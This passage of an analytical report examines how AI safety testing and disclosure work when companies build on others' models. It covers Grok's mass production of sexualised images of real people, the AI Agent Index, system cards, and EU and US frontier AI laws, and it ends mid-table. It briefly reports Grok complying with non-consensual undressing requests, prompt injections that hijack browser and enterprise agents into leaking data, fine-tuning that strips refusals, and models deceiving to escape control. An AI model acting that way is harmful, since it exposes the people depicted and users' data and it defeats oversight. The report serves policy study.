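In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content to Grok Imagine, its newer image and video generator. That month, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate. Imagine was then part of a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

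xAI does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of Aurora or Grok Imagine. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November 2025, about six weeks before the worst of the abuse, and has no tests of making or editing images. It covers harmful text requests, planted instructions, lying, flattery, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons. It even reports that the biology filter missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of those disguised with a prompt injection. The card also mentions a filter for child sexual abuse material, but gives no results for it. xAI clearly knew how to test a filter and publish its failures.

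The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Neither xAI's model card nor X's risk reports therefore covered the image editor, though one company owned both xAI and X. The third prediction is that such gaps appear mainly where several companies' work meets, but this one appeared without any outside supplier.

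### The wave of sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X. Users could tag Grok under someone else's photograph, ask for a change and have Grok post the result publicly. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend of requesting such edits may have begun with adult performers who asked for images of themselves. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold, adds that users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had never appeared to consent.

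On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The *Times* used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to identify sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

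| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million over 11 days |

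The *Times* counted only women and chose a conservative figure. The Center counted men, women and children, and its definition included people in swimwear. None of the three could establish whether each image was made with consent, so the totals don't show how many people were victims.

The Center also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The estimate is based on 101 such images in the sample, though later articles often repeat it as a count. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from an altered picture adds further uncertainty.

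### What the company changed

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later it said it would stop anyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped putting people in bikinis but still put them in leotards, and the new rule did not cover Grok's own app or website. In later tests by Reuters, Grok still made sexualised images of people after the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

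Many of the requests to undress someone were as simple as "put her in a bikini", although the company says that abusers worked hard to get around its safeguards, and some surely did. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports an estimate that Grok had complied with about 90% of such requests since the spring of 2025. The estimate is the recollection of one anonymous person who worked on the image generator, not a measurement.

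Better safeguards were available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan pictures for children and make the AI more cautious when it finds any. But this slows the product down, uses more computing and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Such a filter can be added regardless of who trained the model, so xAI could have used one with FLUX.1 as well as with its own model.

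### Why ownership did not help

The change of owner was only one of several differences between the two periods.

| | FLUX.1 in 2024 | xAI's own models in early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the image model | Black Forest Labs | xAI |
| What a user could start from | A written description | A description or anyone's photograph |
| Who could use it on X | Paying subscribers | Anyone with an account, until 8 January |
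| Published rules | Few details, though nudity was reportedly barred | No pornographic likenesses of people or sexualisation of children |
| Published safety tests of images | None known | None known |

Distribution through X best explains the size of the wave. Users were already asking Grok to undress women in June 2025, when an X post about it drew more than 27 million views, but the wave came only after xAI added image editing to X and Musk promoted the results. xAI owned the model throughout, so ownership cannot explain the timing. The paywall also supports this explanation, because it reduced the number of images without changing the model.

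Distribution would have mattered much less if Grok had refused the requests. Musk had long complained of "over-censoring", one of CNN's sources said, and shortly before the wave he told staff he was unhappy with the limits on Imagine. Product policy was permissive when xAI licensed its image generator and remained so after it built its own.

xAI's AI safety team was also small, with two or three people for most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues' sources. Three senior employees who worked on safety or model behaviour announced their departures in December.

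X and xAI had the same owner, but X's safety teams found it hard to tell which xAI team to contact. They repeatedly warned management that Grok's image tools could produce illegal sexual images, and they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, Gold reports. X usually found child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known images. A newly edited picture has no match, so X needed a different filter once Grok could edit photographs, just as an integrator might after buying a new model.

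xAI may also have stopped buying some of its safety checks. A source questioned whether it still used detection tools from Thorn and Hive, two outside specialists, and thought that relying on Grok instead could be riskier. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, while Hive did not respond. If xAI did replace these tools with its own model, then moving in-house may have weakened its safeguards directly. The evidence is too thin to be sure.

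xAI had weak incentives to prevent harm, most of which fell on people who had not asked Grok for anything. Peru's fishmeal companies used their control of the boats to improve quality because customers paid more for better meal. xAI had similar control over its image generator, but while its safeguards were failing, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December, and X's head of product reported record engagement.

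This fits the fifth prediction, that moving in-house improves testing only when the company bears much of the harm or outsiders can judge its tests. It also fits that xAI began recruiting more safety staff after regulators and the public reacted. But xAI is only one company, with an unusually permissive owner, and it may have run image tests that it never published.

It is also unclear whether a supplier would have stopped the abuse. One worried about its other customers might have demanded better filters or cut xAI off. But Black Forest Labs gave little sign of wanting to do either in 2024, and a supplier cannot take back an open-weight model that its customer has downloaded.

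### Regulators and courts

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation partly concerned whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The duty to update the assessment resembles Boeing's removal record, because in both cases a change to the product means the old approval is no longer enough.

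In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no findings yet. A breach could cost X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). It can therefore pursue the owner of both services only for what happens on X.

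The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January and has not reached a decision. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

In the United States, California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images, and Baltimore sued in March over safety claims it called deceptive. A federal judge in California has refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI also failed to block a Minnesota law against nudification services.

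Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trained Grok on Grok's own abusive outputs (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If so, building the generator in-house let a fault in one version carry over into the next. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that both complaints name SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, along with X Corp. and two companies that formerly carried the xAI name. All the defendants belong to one group, so the states do not have to work out how much blame belongs to an outside supplier.

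The group has blamed its users instead. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In response to the states' lawsuits, the company said that people had made such material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" (Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). When Shane Jones complained about Copilot Designer, Microsoft could send him to its supplier, OpenAI, but xAI had no supplier to send anyone to.

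## What safety reports disclose about bought components

Microsoft, Cursor, Apple and xAI are only four companies, and journalists and regulators watch them far more closely than they watch most integrators. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a broader survey by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, recorded what developers had published about 30 AI agents, which are products that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. About half of these products come from companies that mostly rely on someone else's model, so the survey allows a rough comparison between building and buying.

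### How the researchers built the Index

Staufer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to suggest agents and got 95 candidates. They checked the list against other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese AI.

To be among the 30, a product had to be able to plan, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided and change things on a computer. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and people without programming skills had to be able to use it for general work. Cursor was considered but left out, presumably because the researchers excluded tools that only write code. They kept Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because people can use it for other jobs too. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 that operate a web browser and 13 "enterprise" products that businesses use to build agents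 for office work.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. Each took particular fields across every product, so one person judged all the entries on outside testing, for example. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the researchers settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for mistakes in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand.

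The researchers used public information and did not test the products' behaviour. They wrote "None found" when they found nothing, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist.

The researchers invited developers on 12 December 2025 to correct their entries and asked for replies by 11 January, a period that included the Christmas holidays. About a quarter responded, but they gave substantive comments on only four products. An online form still accepts corrections.

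The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields when the paper first appeared in February 2026. The revised paper reports 227.

### What the developers disclosed

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off part of a computer), the risks the developer assessed, its test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Across the 30 products, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields were empty.

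Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products and gave no information about third-party testing for 23. A chart in the same paper seems to show 21 and 22. The researchers may have counted some entries differently because those entries describe tests of the underlying model rather than the agent. On either count, at least 70% of the products had no published results.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 products with "frontier levels of autonomy", meaning they can do a lot without asking the user. Developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

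The count of four dedicated cards is generous, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with one. The AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, because that card has a section on misuse of agents. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not one of the 30 listed products, though Gemini's entry refers to it.

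It is hard to say whether disclosure is improving. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the previous edition, covered 67 agents and found that 9% had publicly reported safety testing by the developer and 7.5% had external testing. In the new edition, the figures are 17% and 23%. But the researchers dropped many small and academic projects and changed most of the fields, so the increase may only reflect the move to bigger companies.

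An empty field also does not prove that a developer skipped the test, because a company may keep its results private or show them only to large customers. The data end on 31 December 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced their leading models since then.

### Products with their own model and products with a bought one

According to Staufer and colleagues, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers run their own models, and almost everyone else relies on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. By that division, half of the 30 products listed on the AI Agent Index website come from developers that run their own models: five from OpenAI, three from Google, two from Anthropic and five from the Chinese developers. The other 15 come from companies such as Salesforce, Perplexity and HubSpot.

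| Disclosed or reported | Own model (15 products) | Another company's model (15 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of the agent itself | 4 | 0 |
| Any information on outside testing | 6 | 1 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 3 | 5 |

If the four disclosures in the first row had been spread across products at random, all four would be in the own-model group about 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the disclosures came from only three companies, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

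The second row combines the paper with individual entries. The outside testers include SecureBio for ChatGPT Agent's biology tests and Irregular for Codex's hacking tests, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* and *Codex* pages. The one product in the right-hand column is HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents. A security firm had tried to break into it, but HubSpot gave no method or results.

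The incident counts are weak evidence of which group is safer, because researchers look for faults in popular products and some incidents are misuse by customers. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and its listed incident is a spying campaign that attackers used it to carry out.

The two groups also sell different kinds of products. Eleven of the 15 products with bought models are enterprise tools, compared with two of the 15 from companies that run their own models.

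| Type of product | Own model: agent tests disclosed | Bought model: agent tests disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Browser | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Enterprise | 0 of 2 | 0 of 11 |

Companies with their own models did no better than the others among browser and enterprise products. They did better among chat products, but that comparison includes only two products with bought models.

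Google's safety disclosures vary greatly with the type of product. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini* page lists tests for weapons, hacking and deception. According to the index's *Gemini Enterprise* page, researchers found no risk assessment, safety results or outside testing for that product, even though it presumably runs on a Gemini model. In June 2025 somebody reported to Google that planted instructions could make Gemini Enterprise leak data without the user clicking on anything. Although Google owned both the model and the product, a reader could not learn whether it had tested for this kind of attack.

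The own-model group also varies widely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for all four disclosures. Moonshot, which makes its own Kimi models, tied for last place with Manus, which uses another company's model. Each had information for only one of the eight safety fields. The researchers used Mandarin and English sources, so language alone is unlikely to explain Moonshot's score.

The comparison also favours companies that build their own models. The AI Agent Index was meant to record the safety of the agent and leave out tests of the underlying model unless they bore on the agent. But its results for Gemini come from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salesforce's Agentforce can run models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which have published safety tests, yet the Index's *Agentforce* page has "None found" for risk assessment, results and outside testing. The Index seems to have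 counted tests of a model for its maker's product but not for a customer's product that might run the same model.

Google had linked the card to its product and Salesforce had not, so Staufer and colleagues could reasonably defend treating them differently. If they had treated the two cases the same way, the gap between the groups would be smaller. Most products built on bought models would get credit for their suppliers' tests of dangerous capabilities, and both groups would have very few tests of the finished agent.

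That fits the third prediction, that tests are missing mostly for the harness and the connections. It is also evidence against blaming the gaps on buying, since 11 of the 15 products built on the company's own model had no agent tests either.

Dependence on three model families lets evaluators learn something about hundreds of products by concentrating on a handful of models, an advantage that the table doesn't show. But products that use the same model also share its faults. Nine of the 13 enterprise tools let customers choose among several companies' models, which makes it easier to stop using a faulty one but also increases the number of combinations that somebody would have to test.

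### What model developers publish about use

Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores suppliers rather than products. According to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and added four companies in 2025, so the size of the fall is unreliable. Some individual drops were large, though, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, after it released its Llama 4 models without a technical report.

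The most relevant weakness for integrators is that almost the whole industry publishes very little about how people use its models. If a supplier discovers that one of its models gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, outsiders cannot tell whether people use that model mostly to write code or to answer patients' questions. If the model is one that users download, the supplier may not know either.

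Developers that release a model's weights may disclose little else about it. Open-weight developers scored higher on transparency than closed ones on average, mainly because IBM and AI21 Labs scored very high. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, were all quite secretive, so a company that builds on one of their models has little information to help it decide which tests to run.

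Customers may learn little about a product from its supplier's openness, as IBM's results show. IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the transparency index's history, and it was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. But the AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* page, which covers IBM's tool for building agents, lists "None found" for risk assessment, safety results and outside testing. The two surveys measure different things, so both results can be right. A customer who saw only the 95 would probably assume that IBM had also published safety tests of watsonx Orchestrate.

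The Agent Index's rule about who runs their own models also looks too simple, because IBM and Microsoft both develop models. Moving both companies' products to the own-model group would change the first row of the comparison to 4 of 17 against 0 of 13.

xAI and Midjourney scored 14, near the bottom. Stanford University's summary adds that they share nothing about their models' risks, which seems too harsh on xAI, given that it had published safety tests of Grok 4 in August 2025.

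### Five questions to ask of a system card

An integrator that reads a supplier's system card needs to know five things:

- whether it names parts that came from other companies
- whether the tests covered the deployed product or only the model
- whether they covered every place where the model is sold
- what the integrator has to add
- whom to tell when something goes wrong

The table applies these questions to four cards from 2025 and to the documentation of products that use the models the cards describe. OpenAI's gpt-oss card represents open-weight models.

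| Question | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, cited for Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited for Gemini | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose parts? | OpenAI's own model; outside firms created the biology test sets | Anthropic's own model; users can connect outside tools | Google's own model | OpenAI's weights; the integrator chooses everything else |
| Product or model? | Product | Model, with a section on misuse of agents | Model; Computer Use has a separate card | Model |
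| Every place it is sold? | One product; the ChatGPT Atlas browser has no agent card | One of several models that Claude Code can run | No results found for Gemini Enterprise | No customer's product |
| What must others add? | Users supervise sensitive tasks | Users approve edits and commands by default | Enterprise customers choose how strictly a filter acts | Some integrators need extra safeguards |
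| Where to report a fault? | General bug bounty and one for biological risks | Vulnerability disclosure programme | Bug bounty | The integrator, for faults in its product |

The ChatGPT Agent card answers the second question best. OpenAI tested the agent for risks including jailbreaks, prompt injection, hacking and help with biological weapons. It had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for "High" capability as a precaution.

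Testing one system is a poor substitute for testing the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card compares the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on harmful requests that combined text and pictures. The agent answered 97.9% of the hateful requests safely, compared with 93.1% for o3. On requests about planning attacks, the agent scored 99.5% and o3 scored 100%. The differences are small but go in both directions, so OpenAI could not have just added a safety margin to o3's results instead of testing the agent.

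Staufer and colleagues attribute some of ChatGPT Agent's safety to OpenAI's control of everything from the model to the product. This is partly right. OpenAI trained the model to resist planted instructions, which a company licensing a hosted model usually can't do. But OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory at launch, and any integrator that writes its own harness could do the same with a bought model.

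A card about the product can still have gaps. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming (secretly working against their developers' aims) but apparently did not test ChatGPT Agent for it. The critique also says it is unclear what result in the hacking tests would have worried OpenAI. An integrator reading such a card would learn that the developer had run a test, but not how close the product came to failing it.

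Safety reports are weakest on the question about places of sale. Claude Code lets users choose among Anthropic's models, so the Opus 4.5 card applies only to users who pick that model. xAI did better in 2025 by reporting evaluations of Grok 4 for both its consumer website and the API that businesses use, though its later cards were vaguer about which filters applied where.

The first question is easy to answer for these four cards because each developer made its own model, but it is harder for integrators. The researchers could not determine which model runs Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and the AI Agent Index's *Comet* page lists it only as "unsure". Customers therefore do not know whose system card to read. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against planted instructions, but Staufer and colleagues found no test results for Comet. Brave, which makes a competing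 browser, found that instructions planted in a web page could hijack Comet.

Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults, only partly answer the fifth question. Developers of 18 of the 30 products had a bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities. These programmes are more useful to a security researcher who has found a way to steal data than to a customer whose agent has deleted the wrong files. The records are also inconsistent. The page for OpenAI's Codex has "None found" for bug bounties, although the page for ChatGPT Agent lists a general OpenAI bounty.

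None of the 45 fields covers whether an integrator must tell its supplier about a fault, or whether the supplier must warn its other customers. Contracts may require both, but a customer comparing products has no way to find out.

### Notices that pass the work on

OpenAI warned that some users of its gpt-oss weights would need to add safeguards. The warning is fair, because OpenAI doesn't know whether a customer is building a game or a medical adviser and so can't say exactly which safeguards each customer needs.

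But a general notice like this leaves each developer to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. The companies most likely to need them, small ones without safety staff, are the least likely to realise it. OpenAI also cannot check afterwards whether developers have added them.

Companies that sell tools for building agents also pass safety work on to their customers, even when the model stays on a supplier's servers. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about any that were built in. Seven of the 13 enterprise products had documented guardrails that customers could set up but no documented sandboxing. Enterprise tools also generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

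Several companies can each supply part of an AI agent. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies templates and a protective layer, and a business fills in the templates to make, for example, an agent that updates customer records. OpenAI does not know what the business wrote, the business cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. If the agent emails one customer's details to another, each of the three companies could say that another was responsible for the step that failed.

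Some notices are much more useful than others. Salesforce separates public actions from private ones and advises customers to verify a person's identity before allowing the private ones. A business can follow this advice and test whether it works. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* page describes similarly concrete controls over which apps an agent may use, though the researchers found no published risk assessment or safety results for the product.

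Default settings probably matter more than any notice, because they work even when nobody reads the documentation. Gemini Enterprise's filter blocks suspicious prompts and answers unless the customer sets it to only report them. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a business can let agents run in the background without approval. Both suppliers start with the safer setting and leave the customer to choose whether to weaken it, but an open-weight supplier can't do this with filters.

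Security certificates can mislead customers into thinking someone has done the remaining work. Agentforce has at least six, covering areas such as data security, payment cards and health records, and 25 of the 30 products had some documented standard. These certificates are worth having, but an auditor can confirm that a company stores its data securely without checking whether its agent will give that data to a stranger who asks for it.

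## Which company the AI safety laws bind

When a supplier warns that some products will need extra safeguards, each integrator decides for itself whether its product is one of them. A law could settle the matter by naming the company that has to run the tests, but the main AI safety laws usually name the one that trained the model. The EU's AI Act also gives some duties to product makers, and it can treat an integrator that heavily retrains a model as the model's maker. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only companies that train the very largest models. Our small company could sell its coding assistant in all of these places, and none of these laws would require it to test the finished product.

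### Model providers and system providers in the EU

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that companies build from them. The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

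If a company pays another to develop a model and then releases it under its own name, the Commission treats the company that released it as the provider. Apple would therefore probably be the provider of its Cloud Pro model even if Google did much of the training. A company that puts its own model into its own product has to follow the rules for models as well as those for products, so an integrator that switches to a model of its own takes on more duties.

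Model providers have to write two documents. One covers how the provider tested the model and what the results were, and regulators can ask to see it. The other is for integrators, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists its contents, including the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, what an integrator needs to run it and where the data came from. The list does not include test results. Providers do have to help integrators understand the model's capabilities and limitations, which may mean sharing some results, but only the regulator is entitled to the full set.

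An integrator that downloads its model may not get even that much. Developers of an open-weight model can skip both documents if anyone may freely use, modify and share the model, it is free of charge, and it does not pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights, the architecture and usage information already makes a model transparent, but this tells an integrator little about what the developer tested.

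The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models, open-weight or not, must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The duties for model providers began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

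Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter is about models, but under it, providers should also consider the software that others are likely to build the model into, because that software can change how well safeguards work. They should also tell integrators how to report serious incidents. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refuse less often once they have tools, which is a good reason to consider that software. But a provider can only guess what software most of its customers will build, and the Code does not require those customers to test it.

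An integrator can also become responsible for a model it has never modified. If a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, but an integrator builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider. The integrator would then have to explain to regulators how the developer trained the model.

### High-risk products and Article 25

The makers of AI products have substantial testing duties of their own only if the product is "high-risk", a category that includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it before selling it and report serious incidents. It can't do all of this without help from its suppliers, so Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance that each supplier will give.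 This is the closest the Act comes to making a supplier and an integrator plan their tests together.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need to sign an agreement with the companies that use them, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. If a hiring product combines an open-weight model with an open-source safety filter, its maker needs an agreement with the model's developer but not with the filter's. The rule makes sense because the model is harder to understand than the filter. But it may be difficult to follow, because a developer that lets anyone download its weights has little reason to negotiate with every company that does.

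A customer can also turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If a business starts using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, the business takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate, unless it had clearly told customers not to use its system for high-risk purposes.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Our small company's coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, so even then Article 25 would not help the company get more information from its supplier.

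### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not define how much an integrator must change a model to become the provider of the new version. According to the Commission, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses further training that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Microsoft uses the same fraction to decide when to screen a model it has bought.

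If the integrator does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

A relative limit has a technical justification: training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed limit would be stricter for integrators that chose bigger models. But it also has the strange result that companies using similar amounts of computing can have very different duties. If a base model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an integrator could add almost 10²⁵ more without becoming a provider, while a company that used slightly more than 10²⁵ to train a model from scratch would have all the duties that come with systemic risk.

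The one-third limit is also far too high to catch damage to refusals, which Qi and colleagues caused with ten examples. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit and calls it forward-looking. Its guidelines leave some room to treat a smaller modification as significant, since the fraction is only an indicator. The FAQ sounds firmer, saying that integrators become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

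An integrator that passes the limit must document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the base model had systemic risk, the Commission assumes the new version does too, so the integrator must evaluate it and report serious incidents. This is the only case in which EU law clearly requires new dangerous-capability tests because someone has modified a bought model.

When an integrator fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the supplier may still count as the company that modified it, because the supplier controls the weights throughout. The supplier's duty to keep assessing its model would then extend to versions fine-tuned on the integrator's data.

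### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

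The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires all frontier developers to publish a short report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, stating, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Illinois requirements are very similar. None of these laws prescribes particular tests. Each large developer sets its own danger thresholds and decides how much a model can change before it needs a new report.

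| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
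| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | – | – | Every year, for large developers |

These deadlines apply to very few incidents. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property
- a loss of control over the model that injures or kills someone
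- theft of or tampering with the weights that injures or kills someone
- deception by the model to escape its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

The laws would not normally require a report about a coding assistant that deleted a customer's database, or about Grok's sexualised images. They also exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. That is fair to suppliers, but the laws do not require the harness's maker to report the harm when the harness is at fault.

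The developer's deadline starts only when it learns of the incident. An integrator may hear about it first from its own customers, and these laws do not require it to tell the supplier. The integrator can report to the state voluntarily, as any member of the public can. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new AI office add reporting requirements, apparently including plans for sharing information after an incident. The office could use that power to ensure that a supplier's other customers are warned.

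New York's penalties for failing to report are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report would break the law without facing these penalties.

A test like Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 on Bing users in India might not count as a release under these laws. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use or for combining with other software. Handing a frontier model to an integrator would normally count, so the developer's report would be due by then. But sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment. If a developer shared a frontier model for evaluation today and the integrator quietly tested it on the public, the developer could argue that it had not deployed the model. The integrator would not have to report either,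 because it had not trained the model.

The Illinois audits come closest to an outside check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The audit checks whether the developer followed the law, and it does not have to examine any customer's product.

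DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the auditors. Auditors might then be more willing to risk losing a customer over a harsh audit, because they could lose their licence for a careless one.

### Where Composer 2 would fall

Composer 2 is a good test of these thresholds because only about a quarter of the computing used to build it came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, according to a Cursor executive cited in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

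Neither company has published the number of operations, but a standard rule of thumb gives a reasonable estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data: two to process the token and four to learn from it. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token, so only those count. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives about 15 trillion tokens of training on top of the earlier Kimi K2, for which Moonshot had reported 15.5 trillion. The base model therefore took about

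6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If that was a quarter of the total, the finished model took about 2.3 × 10²⁵, of which Cursor's own training was about 1.8 × 10²⁵.

| Threshold | Operations | Figure for Composer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
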